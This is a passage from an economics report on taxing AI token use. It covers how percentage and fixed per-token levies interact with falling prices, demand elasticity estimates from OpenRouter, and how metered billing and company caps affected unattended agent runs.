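The levy would have to be 100% to delay a given price by a year if prices halve each year, and 900% if they fall tenfold each year. The average price on OpenRouter hardly fell in 2025, so the formula gives no date when falling prices would cancel the levy. Customers who keep trading up to better models would continue to pay more than they did before the levy.

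Falling prices therefore cancel a percentage levy sooner for people who need only a fixed level of capability than for people who want the newest models. This is a drawback if the aim is to stop deliberate misuse. Once a model is good enough to help with a particular crime, a 10% levy means that help reaches any given price perhaps two weeks later. The delay would matter only if someone used the time, for instance to fix the software that attackers were about to target.

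The formula also assumes a smooth decline, whereas real prices fall in jumps. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, even users paying a 400% levy would have been back at the old price the same day. According to the data company YipitData, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 67% with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, enough to cancel a 200% levy. Even the 20% cut from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would have cancelled a 25% levy.

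Once falling prices have cancelled a 10% levy in this sense, buyers pay no more than they used to, but they still pay 10% more than they would without the levy, so they presumably use somewhat less AI. The levy on the same tokens does shrink in money terms, from 10 cents when they cost $1 to 1 cent when they cost 10 cents.

### Why a fixed levy behaves differently

A fixed levy, charged as a set sum per million tokens, makes up a growing share of the bill as prices fall. A levy of $0.50 adds 50% to the cost of a million tokens when they are priced at $1, and about 700% when they are priced at $0.07, which businesses were paying for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano in April 2026. In the next table, the price starts at $1 per million tokens and falls tenfold each year.

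| | No levy | 50% levy | $0.50 levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| After one year | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| After two years | $0.01 | $0.015 | $0.51 |

The two levies start out equal, but the buyer is back to paying $1 after 64 days under the percentage levy and 110 days under the fixed one. More importantly, under the fixed levy the buyer always pays at least $0.50 per million tokens, however cheap the tokens become.

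A fixed sum is also closer to the Pigouvian idea, because the harm an activity does to other people doesn't shrink when the activity gets cheaper to supply. In the invented market of the previous section, a levy of $0.46 is 46% of a $1 price. If the price fell to $0.10, a percentage levy would have to rise to 460% to charge the same amount.

But a fixed levy raises prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest models, which are often the weakest. In Ramp's April figures, GPT-5.5 cost $1.42 per million tokens, about 20 times as much as GPT-5-nano. Adding a levy of $0.50 to each would reduce that ratio to 3.4, and some customers would presumably decide that the better model was now worth the difference. If the main danger comes from the most capable models, a fixed levy would therefore give people a reason to switch to the more dangerous ones. A percentage levy would leave the ratio between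 the two prices unchanged. A government could also charge more per token for more capable models, but it would then have to decide which models those are and keep revising the list.

A fixed levy would also make agents much more expensive to run, because caching doesn't reduce it. At $0.50 per million tokens, it would add about 5 cents to the 8-cent agent step, which is an advantage if the levy is meant to discourage long unattended runs.

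Falling prices don't reduce a fixed per-token levy, but more efficient models can reduce the levy on each job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same job, the levy on that job is also halved.

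## How much token use responds to price

Even a levy that raises prices for years reduces use only as far as buyers respond to the higher price. The invented market used earlier assumed that harmless users have a price elasticity of 1.1, meaning that their use falls by about 1.1% when the price rises by 1%. This matches the most careful estimate available, but that estimate measures how customers choose between competing sellers of the same model. A general levy would raise every seller's price at once, so total use would probably fall by much less.

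Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, because it publishes prices and daily token counts for each model. But it handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers switch models easily, so they may respond to price more than most buyers do.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate how price affects token use. Each of their 32,539 observations records how many tokens of one model a host served on one day, along with the host's input price, speed, delay before answering and the longest text it accepted. They fitted three versions of a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another while others stay fixed.

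| What the regression adjusts for | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's copy of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The version that adjusts only for the date compares hosts of different models. Better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides part of the effect of price, so 0.55 is too low. Controlling for the model limits the comparison to hosts that sell the same thing, and the elasticity doubles. Even then, the cheaper host might also be better in some way the data don't record. The strictest version deals with this by testing whether a host sells more of a model than usual when its price for that model falls relative to its rivals' prices. It also removes anything that affected all copies of the model that day, such as a burst of publicity.

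The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, because hosts of the same closed model charge almost identical prices. It provides no direct evidence about demand for GPT or Claude.

OpenRouter lets customers either name a host or leave the choice to its routing software, which takes price into account. When a host cuts its price, the software may send it more requests even if no customer notices. Part of the 1.11 therefore reflects the software's response to price rather than customers' own decisions. If busy hosts tend to raise their prices, however, high prices will coincide with high use, and the regression will understate how much customers cut their use when prices rise.

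Demirer and colleagues called these elasticities preliminary. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 includes four of the working paper's six main findings but leaves out the elasticities.

### Why the whole market responds less

Suppose ten hosts sell the same model and each serves 100 units a day. One of them raises its price by 10% and loses 11 units. Nine go to the other hosts, one to each, and customers stop buying the remaining two. The elasticity for this host is 1.1. Now suppose all ten raise their prices by 10%. Each host still loses 11 units but gains one from each of the other nine, for a net loss of two. The elasticity for the market is 0.2.

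The numbers are invented, but the logic applies to any market in which customers can switch. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller than their estimate. The larger figure would apply to a levy that covered only some hosts, because most of the tokens those hosts lost would go to hosts outside the levy.

A student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), allows a rough estimate of the gap. It uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The list prices of individual models barely changed in that period, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 broader products, such as all of one developer's budget models. A product's average price changes when the developer changes a price or launches a model, and also when customers switch between models in the group. Because demand can affect these averages, Lisk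 used only the part of each price that could be predicted from the competition the product faced, such as its number of rivals.

The resulting elasticity is 0.78 for a single product. In this kind of model, the response to a rise in all prices at once equals the price coefficient multiplied by the share of the potential market that is not buying on OpenRouter. Lisk's coefficient is 0.211, and the thesis assumes that this share is one half, so the market-wide elasticity is about

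0.211 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

On these figures, about 86% of the use a product loses when its price rises goes to other products on OpenRouter.

Lisk derived the 0.11 from a formula rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes the same outside share in every week, so the data contain no record of anyone leaving OpenRouter. Changing the assumed size of the market raised even the single-product elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10. The outside share also includes people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, whom a general levy would also tax. Still, the calculation shows that total use can barely respond to price even when the elasticity for each product is near one.

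A firmer result of the thesis is that customers mostly switch from one closed model to another, or from one open model to another. A price rise for one model moved demand to others in the same group about 15 times as strongly as to models in the other group. This suggests that a levy on closed models alone would move fairly few customers to open ones, although the data end before open models came to account for most of OpenRouter's traffic in 2026.

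Some of a cheap model's customers are new to the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that certain releases mainly attracted new users while others took users from rivals. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced earlier versions, whereas Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without immediately reducing the use of other models. Flash cost only about 15 cents per million tokens, but it was also new and capable, so its growth is at best weak evidence about the effect of price.

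### Comparing different models

Aubakirova and colleagues found a far lower elasticity in the same marketplace. They plotted each model's total use against its average cost per token and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They concluded that demand is relatively inelastic, meaning that it responds little to price.

The models differ in much more than price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B Instruct at about 5 cents, yet customers used roughly 9,000 times as many Claude tokens. Claude was both expensive and popular because it was much better. Across hundreds of models, this pattern offsets the tendency of higher prices to reduce use, which flattens the line.

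Demirer and colleagues' date-only regression has the same flaw, and the estimated elasticity doubled when they compared like with like. The slope of 0.05 to 0.07 is therefore almost certainly too low for any single model. It may be closer to the truth for the market as a whole, but only by coincidence, because a comparison between models does not show what happens when all their prices rise together.

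### A half-price offer in the summer of 2026

Large, sudden price changes should be more informative, and OpenAI made some in July 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when two new models, Terra and Luna, were half price on its marketplace from July 27 to August 14. On July 30 OpenAI also cut its list prices, bringing Luna down to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). For the rest of the offer, the combined discount was 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Sol, a more powerful model launched on the same day, stayed at full price throughout the offer, so it serves as a comparison.

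Average daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and that of Luna 13.8-fold, compared with 1.11-fold for Sol. If Sol shows how much the others would have grown anyway, the elasticity for Terra is

ln(5.6 / 1.11) / ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 1.8

and the same calculation for Luna gives about 1.1.

Like the estimate from competing hosts, these elasticities are for single products. OpenRouter reports that roughly three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers, but a developer's share can fall without any drop in use, and most rival developers sold slightly more tokens during the offer. Some of the additional use was therefore probably new to OpenRouter, though it may have come from customers who had been buying directly from OpenAI and could pay half as much through OpenRouter.

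The models were also less than three weeks old when the offer began. Fradkin found that use of a new model typically grows fast at first and settles within weeks. Use of a cheap general-purpose model may also grow faster than use of an expensive one like Sol, whatever the price.

The end of the offer is more relevant to a levy, because losing the half-price discount doubled what customers paid for both models overnight, even though the list-price cuts remained. Of more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the offer, only about 32% used them over the next six days. Yet OpenRouter says average daily tokens were 38% higher than during the offer, mostly because of a few very large customers. Many of those who left had presumably only been trying the models out, and six days is too short to show what big companies will do once they review their bills.

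### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after the steam engine became more efficient, because people found so many more uses for steam. The Jevons effect is a rise in total use of a resource, and in spending on it, after it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. It requires an elasticity above one. Suppose that the price of a million tokens falls from $1 to $0.50 and that customers were buying 100 units:

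| Elasticity | Units bought at $0.50 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | $71 |
| 1 | 200 | $100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | $141 |

Customers use more tokens in every row but spend more only in the last. If prices follow costs, spending also tracks the computing power used to produce the tokens. When each token needs half as much computing, total computing rises only if token use more than doubles.

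Demirer and colleagues' best estimate, 1.11, is just above the threshold. Since the market-wide figure must be smaller, they conclude that the Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but they leave open whether it operates over years. Firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so a price change may have little effect in the month it happens but a large one later. Data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, support the view that firms adjust slowly. In mid-2025, about half of the firms using Azure used a single model, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one.

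AI agents strengthen the case that token use responds strongly to price over time. According to a summary by Galileo Research (2026), the economists Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper inference leads firms to redesign their systems so that each task uses far more computing, through deeper reasoning, longer inputs and several agents working together. They call the resulting demand "super-elastic". For example, a firm might use one model call to answer each customer complaint. After a tenfold fall in price, it might have an agent read the customer's whole history, write three replies and send the best one to a second agent for checking, which could easily take 20 times as many tokens. With the same number of complaints, the elasticity would be ln(20) / ln(10), or about 1.3.

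This kind of growth has no natural limit, because a firm can always pay for another draft or another check. But the mathematical result assumes that more computing keeps improving the work enough. A firm will stop adding agents when the next one no longer improves the answer enough to justify its cost, and that point surely varies a lot between tasks. A firm probably reaches it sooner when answering complaints than when looking for bugs in a large program.

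When prices fall, buyers can also spend their savings on better models instead of more tokens, as OpenRouter's customers did in 2025. The reverse could happen under a levy. A firm facing a 10% tax might keep all its agents running but move some to a cheaper model, which would reduce its bill but not its token count.

Long-run growth in use fits the Jevons effect but doesn't prove it. In Lisk's data, weekly token use tripled in six months while the list prices of individual models hardly changed. Newer models offered more for the same money, and more people learned what they could use them for. A levy would not reverse either change.

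### Two months of flat spending

By the summer of 2026, many investors were relying on the Jevons effect to justify heavy spending on data centres. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calling AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". As support, the article reported that spending had doubled since late 2025, but the figure came from Silicon Data's index of average token prices. A doubling of that index means that customers were paying more per token, so it is not evidence that cheaper tokens led them to spend more.

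Ramp's records of what businesses pay are a better test. Phillips reports that their spending on tokens was flat in August and September, while the number of tokens they used kept rising. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October and the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If the two figures cover roughly the same purchases, token use grew by about 29%.

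When spending stays flat as prices fall, use is rising just enough to offset the lower prices, as it would with an elasticity of one. The October figures give 1.07. This would be the missing market-wide estimate if only price had changed.

But demand was already growing fast. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. The tripling in Lisk's data works out at about 20% a month. Any growth that would have happened at constant prices has to come off the October figure before the rest can count as a response to price:

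| Monthly growth in use that would have happened anyway | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.30 |
| 29% | 0 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Some companies had begun to limit their staff's spending on AI, so underlying growth could even have been negative for a while, which would put the elasticity above 1.07. Part of the fall in the average price also came from customers switching to cheaper models, so that part was not a price cut they were responding to.

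August is a poor month to judge by. Ramp found that typical spending among the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% that month, to $7,205 per employee, but noted that many engineers take holidays then. It had also just raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000 as late transactions came in. By October, typical spending in this group was $10,200 per employee. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers in Ramp's data, so a few large firms can move the total by changing their plans.

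The two months do show that a steep fall in prices need not increase spending right away. Slok had changed his mind by the autumn. According to the Chinese journalist 许, in *AI交易裂缝扩大* ("The cracks in the AI trade widen"), he now suspected that unlimited demand for computing might exist only when computing is nearly free. Slok also described demand as highly sensitive to price, but this is hard to reconcile with flat spending, because spending in such a market would have risen as prices fell. His description better fits how readily customers switch from one model to another.

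The same article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total token demand had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, with demand for the most advanced models growing half as fast. People have evidently found many new uses for cheap tokens. One may be customer support, whose share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If cheaper models made that rise possible, estimates based on a few weeks of data would miss this kind of delayed response.

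### What a levy would do to total use

The next table shows how much total use would fall if sellers passed the full levy on to buyers and buyers had no untaxed alternative. It assumes a constant elasticity ε, so a levy at rate r multiplies use by (1 + r)^−ε.

| Levy | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.2% | −1.0% | −2.2% |
| 10% | −0.9% | −4.7% | −10.0% |
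| 50% | −4.0% | −18.4% | −36.0% |

The 1.1 column is best treated as an upper limit for the first few months, because it comes from customers choosing between hosts. The 0.1 column is close to the figure Lisk's model implies. The true response over a few months probably lies between the two, and 0.5 is a reasonable guess, though no study has measured it directly. After several years, the response could well exceed the last column.

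A 2% levy would barely reduce use in any of these cases. A 10% levy would reduce it noticeably at an elasticity of 0.5, but if use is otherwise growing by 20% a month, it would return to its old level in about eight days. With the same growth and an elasticity of 1.1, a 50% levy would hold use below its starting level for about ten weeks. As long as the levy stayed in place, use would remain lower than it would have been without it.

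The best levy can be higher when elasticity is lower. In the invented market with misusers, the best rate was about $0.85 per million tokens when harmless users had an elasticity of 1.1. If their elasticity is 0.5, the best rate rises to about $1.44, because fewer harmless users stop buying. That levy would cut harmless use by 36% and misuse by about 9%.

The Jevons effect is usually a reason to worry that cheap AI will spread quickly, but a high elasticity would also make a levy more effective. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% levy would reduce use by about 13%. At the same elasticity, however, a tenfold fall in prices would multiply use by 32. Whatever the elasticity, a levy of ordinary size can slow such growth only slightly.

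Nearly all this evidence comes from price cuts, and people may respond differently to increases. A firm that has rebuilt its customer service around agents is unlikely to reverse that because tokens cost 10% more, but the higher price might influence the next system it builds. The clearest recent increase was the launch of Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that businesses adopted it more slowly than expected. But they could keep using the older model at the old price, an option they would not have under a levy on all models.

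### Risky and unattended use

None of these estimates separates risky use from the rest. OpenRouter's data could in principle support estimates for different kinds of use, because the company sorts a sample of about 0.25% of prompts into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. But these categories describe the subject of a request, so they can't be used to separate risky requests from harmless ones. A request to find a flaw in a program would count as programming whether it came from the program's owner or a thief.

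Aubakirova and colleagues say that hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines are very sensitive to cost, while companies pay high prices for work they depend on. If so, careless use, such as runs left going because they are cheap, should shrink more than average when prices rise. But they base this on the same comparison between models that produced the misleading slope, so it is more an informed impression than a finding. There isn't even an impression for deliberate misuse, so the elasticity of 0.1 in the earlier examples is purely an assumption.

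The timing of business use indirectly indicates how much of it runs unattended. Agents that worked around the clock would use about as many tokens on a Sunday as on any other day, or 14% of the week's total. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of ordinary company card transactions was almost the same, at 6.5%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

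Average token prices fell sharply over much of this period, so if cheaper tokens were causing a rush into unattended work, Sunday's share of use should have risen, but it fell. This is a fairly crude test, because agents can also run unsupervised for hours on weekdays. Sunday use may also have grown even as its share fell. If total use tripled over the period, Sunday use nearly doubled. The share may have fallen simply because ordinary offices joined a customer base that had once been mostly start-ups whose programmers worked weekends.

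AI developers could directly measure how token use responds to price. Anthropic already records how long Claude Code works between human inputs, and it cut the price of its top model by 20% with Fable 5.2. If customers who pay by the token let the agent run longer unattended after the cut, and customers on flat-rate plans did not, the difference would be a first estimate of how unattended use responds to price.

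## How billing rules change the use of unattended agents

Token prices can restrain an unattended agent only if someone who could stop it has to pay for each further step, and often nobody in that position does. On a flat-rate plan the next step is free, and at work the employer usually pays. In 2026, several AI companies moved agent use from flat fees to metered billing. This made running an agent several times as expensive for some customers, so it is a much stronger test of whether price restrains agent use than a 10% levy would be.

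### Why long runs cost so much

Because an agent program resends its history at every turn, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, counting both the model's last message and whatever its tools returned. The first turn sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Over 100 turns the input comes to

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

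At $1 per million tokens, 10.1 million tokens cost $10.10. But only 200,000 of these tokens are new. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal rate for the other 9.9 million, the bill is $0.20 + $0.99 = $1.19. The next table repeats this calculation for other lengths, leaving out the charge for output. The last two columns show how much a levy would add to the cost with caching.

| Turns | Input tokens (millions) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | 10% levy | Levy of $0.50 per million |
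|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65 | $0.65 | $0.11 | $0.01 | $0.33 |
| 50 | 2.55 | $2.55 | $0.35 | $0.03 | $1.28 |
| 100 | 10.1 | $10.10 | $1.19 | $0.12 | $5.05 |
| 200 | 40.2 | $40.20 | $4.38 | $0.44 | $20.10 |

Caching makes the run much cheaper, but doubling it from 100 to 200 turns still multiplies the cost by 3.7. As *TurnCost* (2026) explains, the user pays for an early token again at every later turn. The number of turns is also hard to predict. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that an agent with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns on the same task. If every turn adds the same number of tokens, the 18-turn run uses about six times as many input tokens as the 7-turn run.

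As an agent's record of its work grows, re-reading it takes up more of the total cost. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that this share rose from 13% to 53% in one set of real runs and from 30% to 73% in another. In an automated research loop described in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried out 87 machine-learning models, processing 1.2 million fresh tokens and re-reading 185.4 million cached ones. At a tenth of the model's input price of $5 per million tokens, the re-reading would cost about $93. A levy of $0.50 per million tokens would add another $93.

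A fixed levy therefore gets heavier as a run gets longer. This may discourage unattended work, but it also burdens supervised work, because long records build up when a person is present too. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks. Cached re-reads made up 94.8% of 993 million tokens, and the average turn re-read 70,000 tokens early in a session and 372,000 near the end, even though the engineer gave a new instruction about every five calls. Most of the growth happened from one task to the next within a session, with much less within any single task.

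Users can also avoid much of a fixed levy by clearing the record more often. Four runs of 25 turns use 2.6 million input tokens, about a quarter as many as one run of 100. This also saves computing. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task afresh would have cut the engineer's energy use by about 60%. But an agent working from a short summary may lose an early instruction, such as to leave a certain folder alone.

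### When the next step is free

Flat-rate plans can hide nearly all of this cost from the user. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes agents that turned mathematics research papers into proofs a computer can check. The project used Claude subscriptions that cost about $1,200 over six months. At metered rates, the same tokens would have cost $13,681. In the two runs with itemised costs, cached text accounted for about 95% of the metered cost.

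A 10% levy on the subscriptions would have added $120. It might have discouraged the team from subscribing, but once they had paid, it would have given them no reason to stop an agent sooner. A levy of $0.50 per million tokens would have come to about $7,400, six times what the provider received from this customer. No provider could absorb that for long. It would have to tighten its usage caps or start charging by the token, which would probably affect users more than a modest levy would affect customers who already paid by the token.

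Under a flat-rate plan, users who expect to reach their cap have some reason to limit an agent's steps, since a token used tonight is one they can't use tomorrow. Everyone else loses whatever allowance they don't use, which gives them a reason to leave an agent running overnight. The economist Alex Smolin explains in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) that the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more. By that standard, a flat-rate plan encourages too much use even when nobody else is harmed. Adding a corrective levy to the monthly fee wouldn't fix this, because users would still pay nothing extra for each additional token.

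### Anthropic and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into an always-on personal agent. Many people ran it on a Claude subscription until April 4, 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances for it. Anthropic said it would extend the restriction to other companies' agent tools. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that subscribers who wanted to continue had to pay as they went, buy prepaid bundles or use the API. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

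Some users' costs rose as much as 50-fold, according to The Next Web (2026). A contributor to Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* had been using the agent to code, review documents and reorganise files. The metered price was $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with at most $200 a month for the subscription, and the contributor called this unacceptable.

A price rise of this size must have ended some unattended runs, but nobody has published figures for OpenClaw use before and after. The number of people affected is also unclear. The Next Web writes that thousands face higher costs, while Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, writes that Anthropic cut off millions. Some users presumably switched OpenClaw to a cheaper model.

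Anthropic's stated reason was a shortage of computing capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The new rule therefore depended on who made the tool, regardless of whether anyone supervised it.

Another change, which Anthropic announced for June 15, came closer to separating attended from unattended use. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, the subscription would still cover chat and ordinary Claude Code sessions. Other companies' tools, and scripts that call Claude Code automatically, would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, after which API rates would apply. However, a programmer supervising Claude in Zed's editor would use the credit, while someone who started a long session directly in Claude Code and left it unattended would not.

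### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Its coding assistant, Copilot, used to bill by the request. According to GitHub, a quick chat question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. Slesinsky's tax on calls had the same weakness.

On June 1, 2026, GitHub began charging for input, output and cached tokens at API rates. A $10 monthly plan now included $10 of credit, which buys about 125 steps at the 8 cents calculated earlier for a step with a long cached history. Ars Technica (2026) reported that some users had spent a month's credit in less than a day. When the credit ran out, work stopped unless the user bought more, whereas users who ran out of requests under the old rules could continue on a cheaper model. Administrators could also set a budget for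 each user.

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the number of business seats was still growing and that metered use was bringing in significant revenue. In the late-October *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (Microsoft, 2026), chief executive Satya Nadella said that credit consumption by GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled since metering began.

This rules out the idea that metering made businesses and programmers give up on agents, but metering may still have had an effect. The comparison begins with the first metered use, so it would miss a sharp drop on June 1. GitHub also softened the change for existing business customers by including extra credit until the end of August ($30 instead of $19 on one plan and $70 instead of $39 on the other).

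Demand for AI was growing fast anyway. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter rose nearly 68-fold between December 2024 and March 2026, or about 32% a month. At that rate, use would quadruple in five months, so "more than doubled" could mean that metering slowed growth considerably. But credits measure money, so if the average token cost half as much by October, twice the credits would buy four times the tokens.

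Microsoft also reported that agents were submitting six times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub as six months earlier, and that they now opened more than a third of the total. These figures cover every company's coding agents, many of which had different billing rules, and a person may well have supervised the work. Even so, a large drop in agent use seems unlikely in the months when metering spread.

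### Tokenmaxxing and company caps

Metered billing restrains employees less because the employer pays. In early 2026 some employers even rewarded heavy use, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, which gave employees trying to impress a manager a reason to use more tokens. ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reports that Meta held an internal competition for token use, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

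The bills soon changed managers' minds. The Financial Times' *'We created a monster'* names Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta as companies that were reining in AI costs, but of these it describes actual caps only at Uber and Walmart:

| Company | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Uber | Cap of $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool |
| Walmart | Cap on the tokens each employee can use with its in-house agent |
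| Amazon | Told staff to stop using AI for its own sake and dropped its usage leaderboard |
| Meta | Took steps similar to Amazon's |
| Cisco | No cap reported; a senior executive said it had to find money for the tokens its engineers wanted |

Amazon's own leaderboard led engineers to deploy agents just to improve their ranking. This is the clearest case of pointless automated work in the episode.

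Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April. Willison (2026), a software developer, found this unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee is generous. At 8 cents a step, it covers 18,750 steps a month, or roughly 850 every working day. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that the limit applies to each tool separately, so an employee who reaches it on one tool can switch to another.

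A cap stops an unattended run when the budget runs out. A higher price alone doesn't, because nobody is watching the bill during the run and agents are bad at watching it themselves. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict how many tokens they would need for coding tasks. The predictions were only weakly to moderately related to actual use, and every model guessed too low. The agents also tended to keep going on problems they couldn't solve.

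A levy makes a fixed budget run out sooner. In the 100-turn example, with a budget of exactly $1.19, a 10% levy would end the run after about 95 turns, because the last turns are the most expensive and dropping a few of them saves enough to cover the levy. A levy of $0.50 per million tokens would end it after 42 turns. But a company can get the same result without a levy by lowering the budget.

Sellers are beginning to include such limits by default. Microsoft plans to turn on metered billing automatically for new small-business subscriptions to its office assistant, with an adjustable limit for each user. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the resellers who manage these accounts can set the limit to zero. Microsoft postponed the change to early 2027 after resellers complained.

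### Did the cuts make agents safer?

The best-documented response to higher bills was a move to cheaper models. The software company Workato told the Financial Times that its spending rose sevenfold on the day in May when Anthropic switched it to token-based pricing. It encouraged employees to default to older, cheaper Anthropic models rather than restricting their access to AI. Microsoft said in October that 3 million people had used its own low-cost coding model in GitHub Copilot the previous month. A company that keeps its agents after a sevenfold increase is unlikely to give them up because of a 10% levy.

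Companies also had plenty of waste to cut. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On a given problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and accuracy levelled off after the cheaper runs. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A firm that prevented this repetition could save a lot of money and get just as much work done.

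There is much less evidence that people cut back on unattended work itself. Metering may explain part of the fall in Sunday's share of AI use among Ramp's customers, but other causes are plausible. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most, typical spending per employee was higher in October than in July, so any cutback there was brief.

None of these figures separates dangerous runs from harmless ones, and the companies were trying to save money or computing capacity. Ending the leaderboard runs at Amazon probably removed some chances for an accident, since the runs served no purpose and their owners had little reason to check them. But rereading a file ten times is expensive and almost entirely safe, while an agent can delete the wrong file in a single turn. In the worked example, the fortieth turn costs about one cent, and even the levy of $0.50 per million tokens would add only four cents.

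Some ways of saving money could make agents less safe. A cheaper model may be worse at noticing a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, though it may also be less able to do serious damage. When GitHub began metering Copilot's coding sessions, it also began charging credits, plus a fee for computing time, for Copilot's automated code review, so programmers can now save credits by skipping the review.

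## What risky use costs compared with what it pays

Workato kept its agents when its spending rose sevenfold, presumably because they were still worth more than they cost. People who misuse AI can make the same comparison. A government that knew how much they spend on an attempt and how much they earn from it could work out how high a levy would have to be to stop them.

### The break-even test

Suppose that an attempt at fraud has a chance p of succeeding and pays V if it does. It uses k million tokens at a price of P per million, plus a levy of t per million. F covers every other cost, such as an accomplice's pay. On average, the attempt makes money when

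p × V > k × (P + t) + F

so the levy that removes the profit is

t = (p × V − F) / k − P

These two invented cases assume that tokens cost $1 per million. A targeted fraud has a 1% chance of winning $10,000, so it brings in $100 on average. It uses $5 worth of tokens and has $20 in other costs, for a total of $25. Only a levy above $15 per million tokens, 15 times the token price, would stop it. In a mass campaign, each message has a 0.01% chance of winning $25, so it brings in a quarter of a cent on average. It uses 2,000 tokens, which cost a fifth of a cent, and has no other costs. A levy of $0.25 per million tokens would eliminate the profit.

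The test also works for a careless user, with p as the chance that a run is useful. If an overnight run has a 10% chance of saving the user $60 worth of work and uses 5 million tokens, it is worth $6 on average and costs $5. A levy above $0.20 per million tokens would make the run cost more than it is worth.

| | Average gain | Cost with tokens at $1 | Levy that removes the profit, tokens at $1 | Same, tokens at $0.10 |
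|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted fraud | $100 | $25 | $15.00 | $15.90 |
| Mass campaign, per message | $0.0025 | $0.0020 | $0.25 | $1.15 |
| Careless overnight run | $6 | $5 | $0.20 | $1.10 |

A levy of $0.50 would stop both the mass campaign and the careless run while tokens cost $1, but neither once the price falls to 10 cents. The campaigner can also cut the tokens per message by nine-tenths by sending each text to ten people. If the shared text works just as well, the levy would have to reach $11.50 to stop the campaign.

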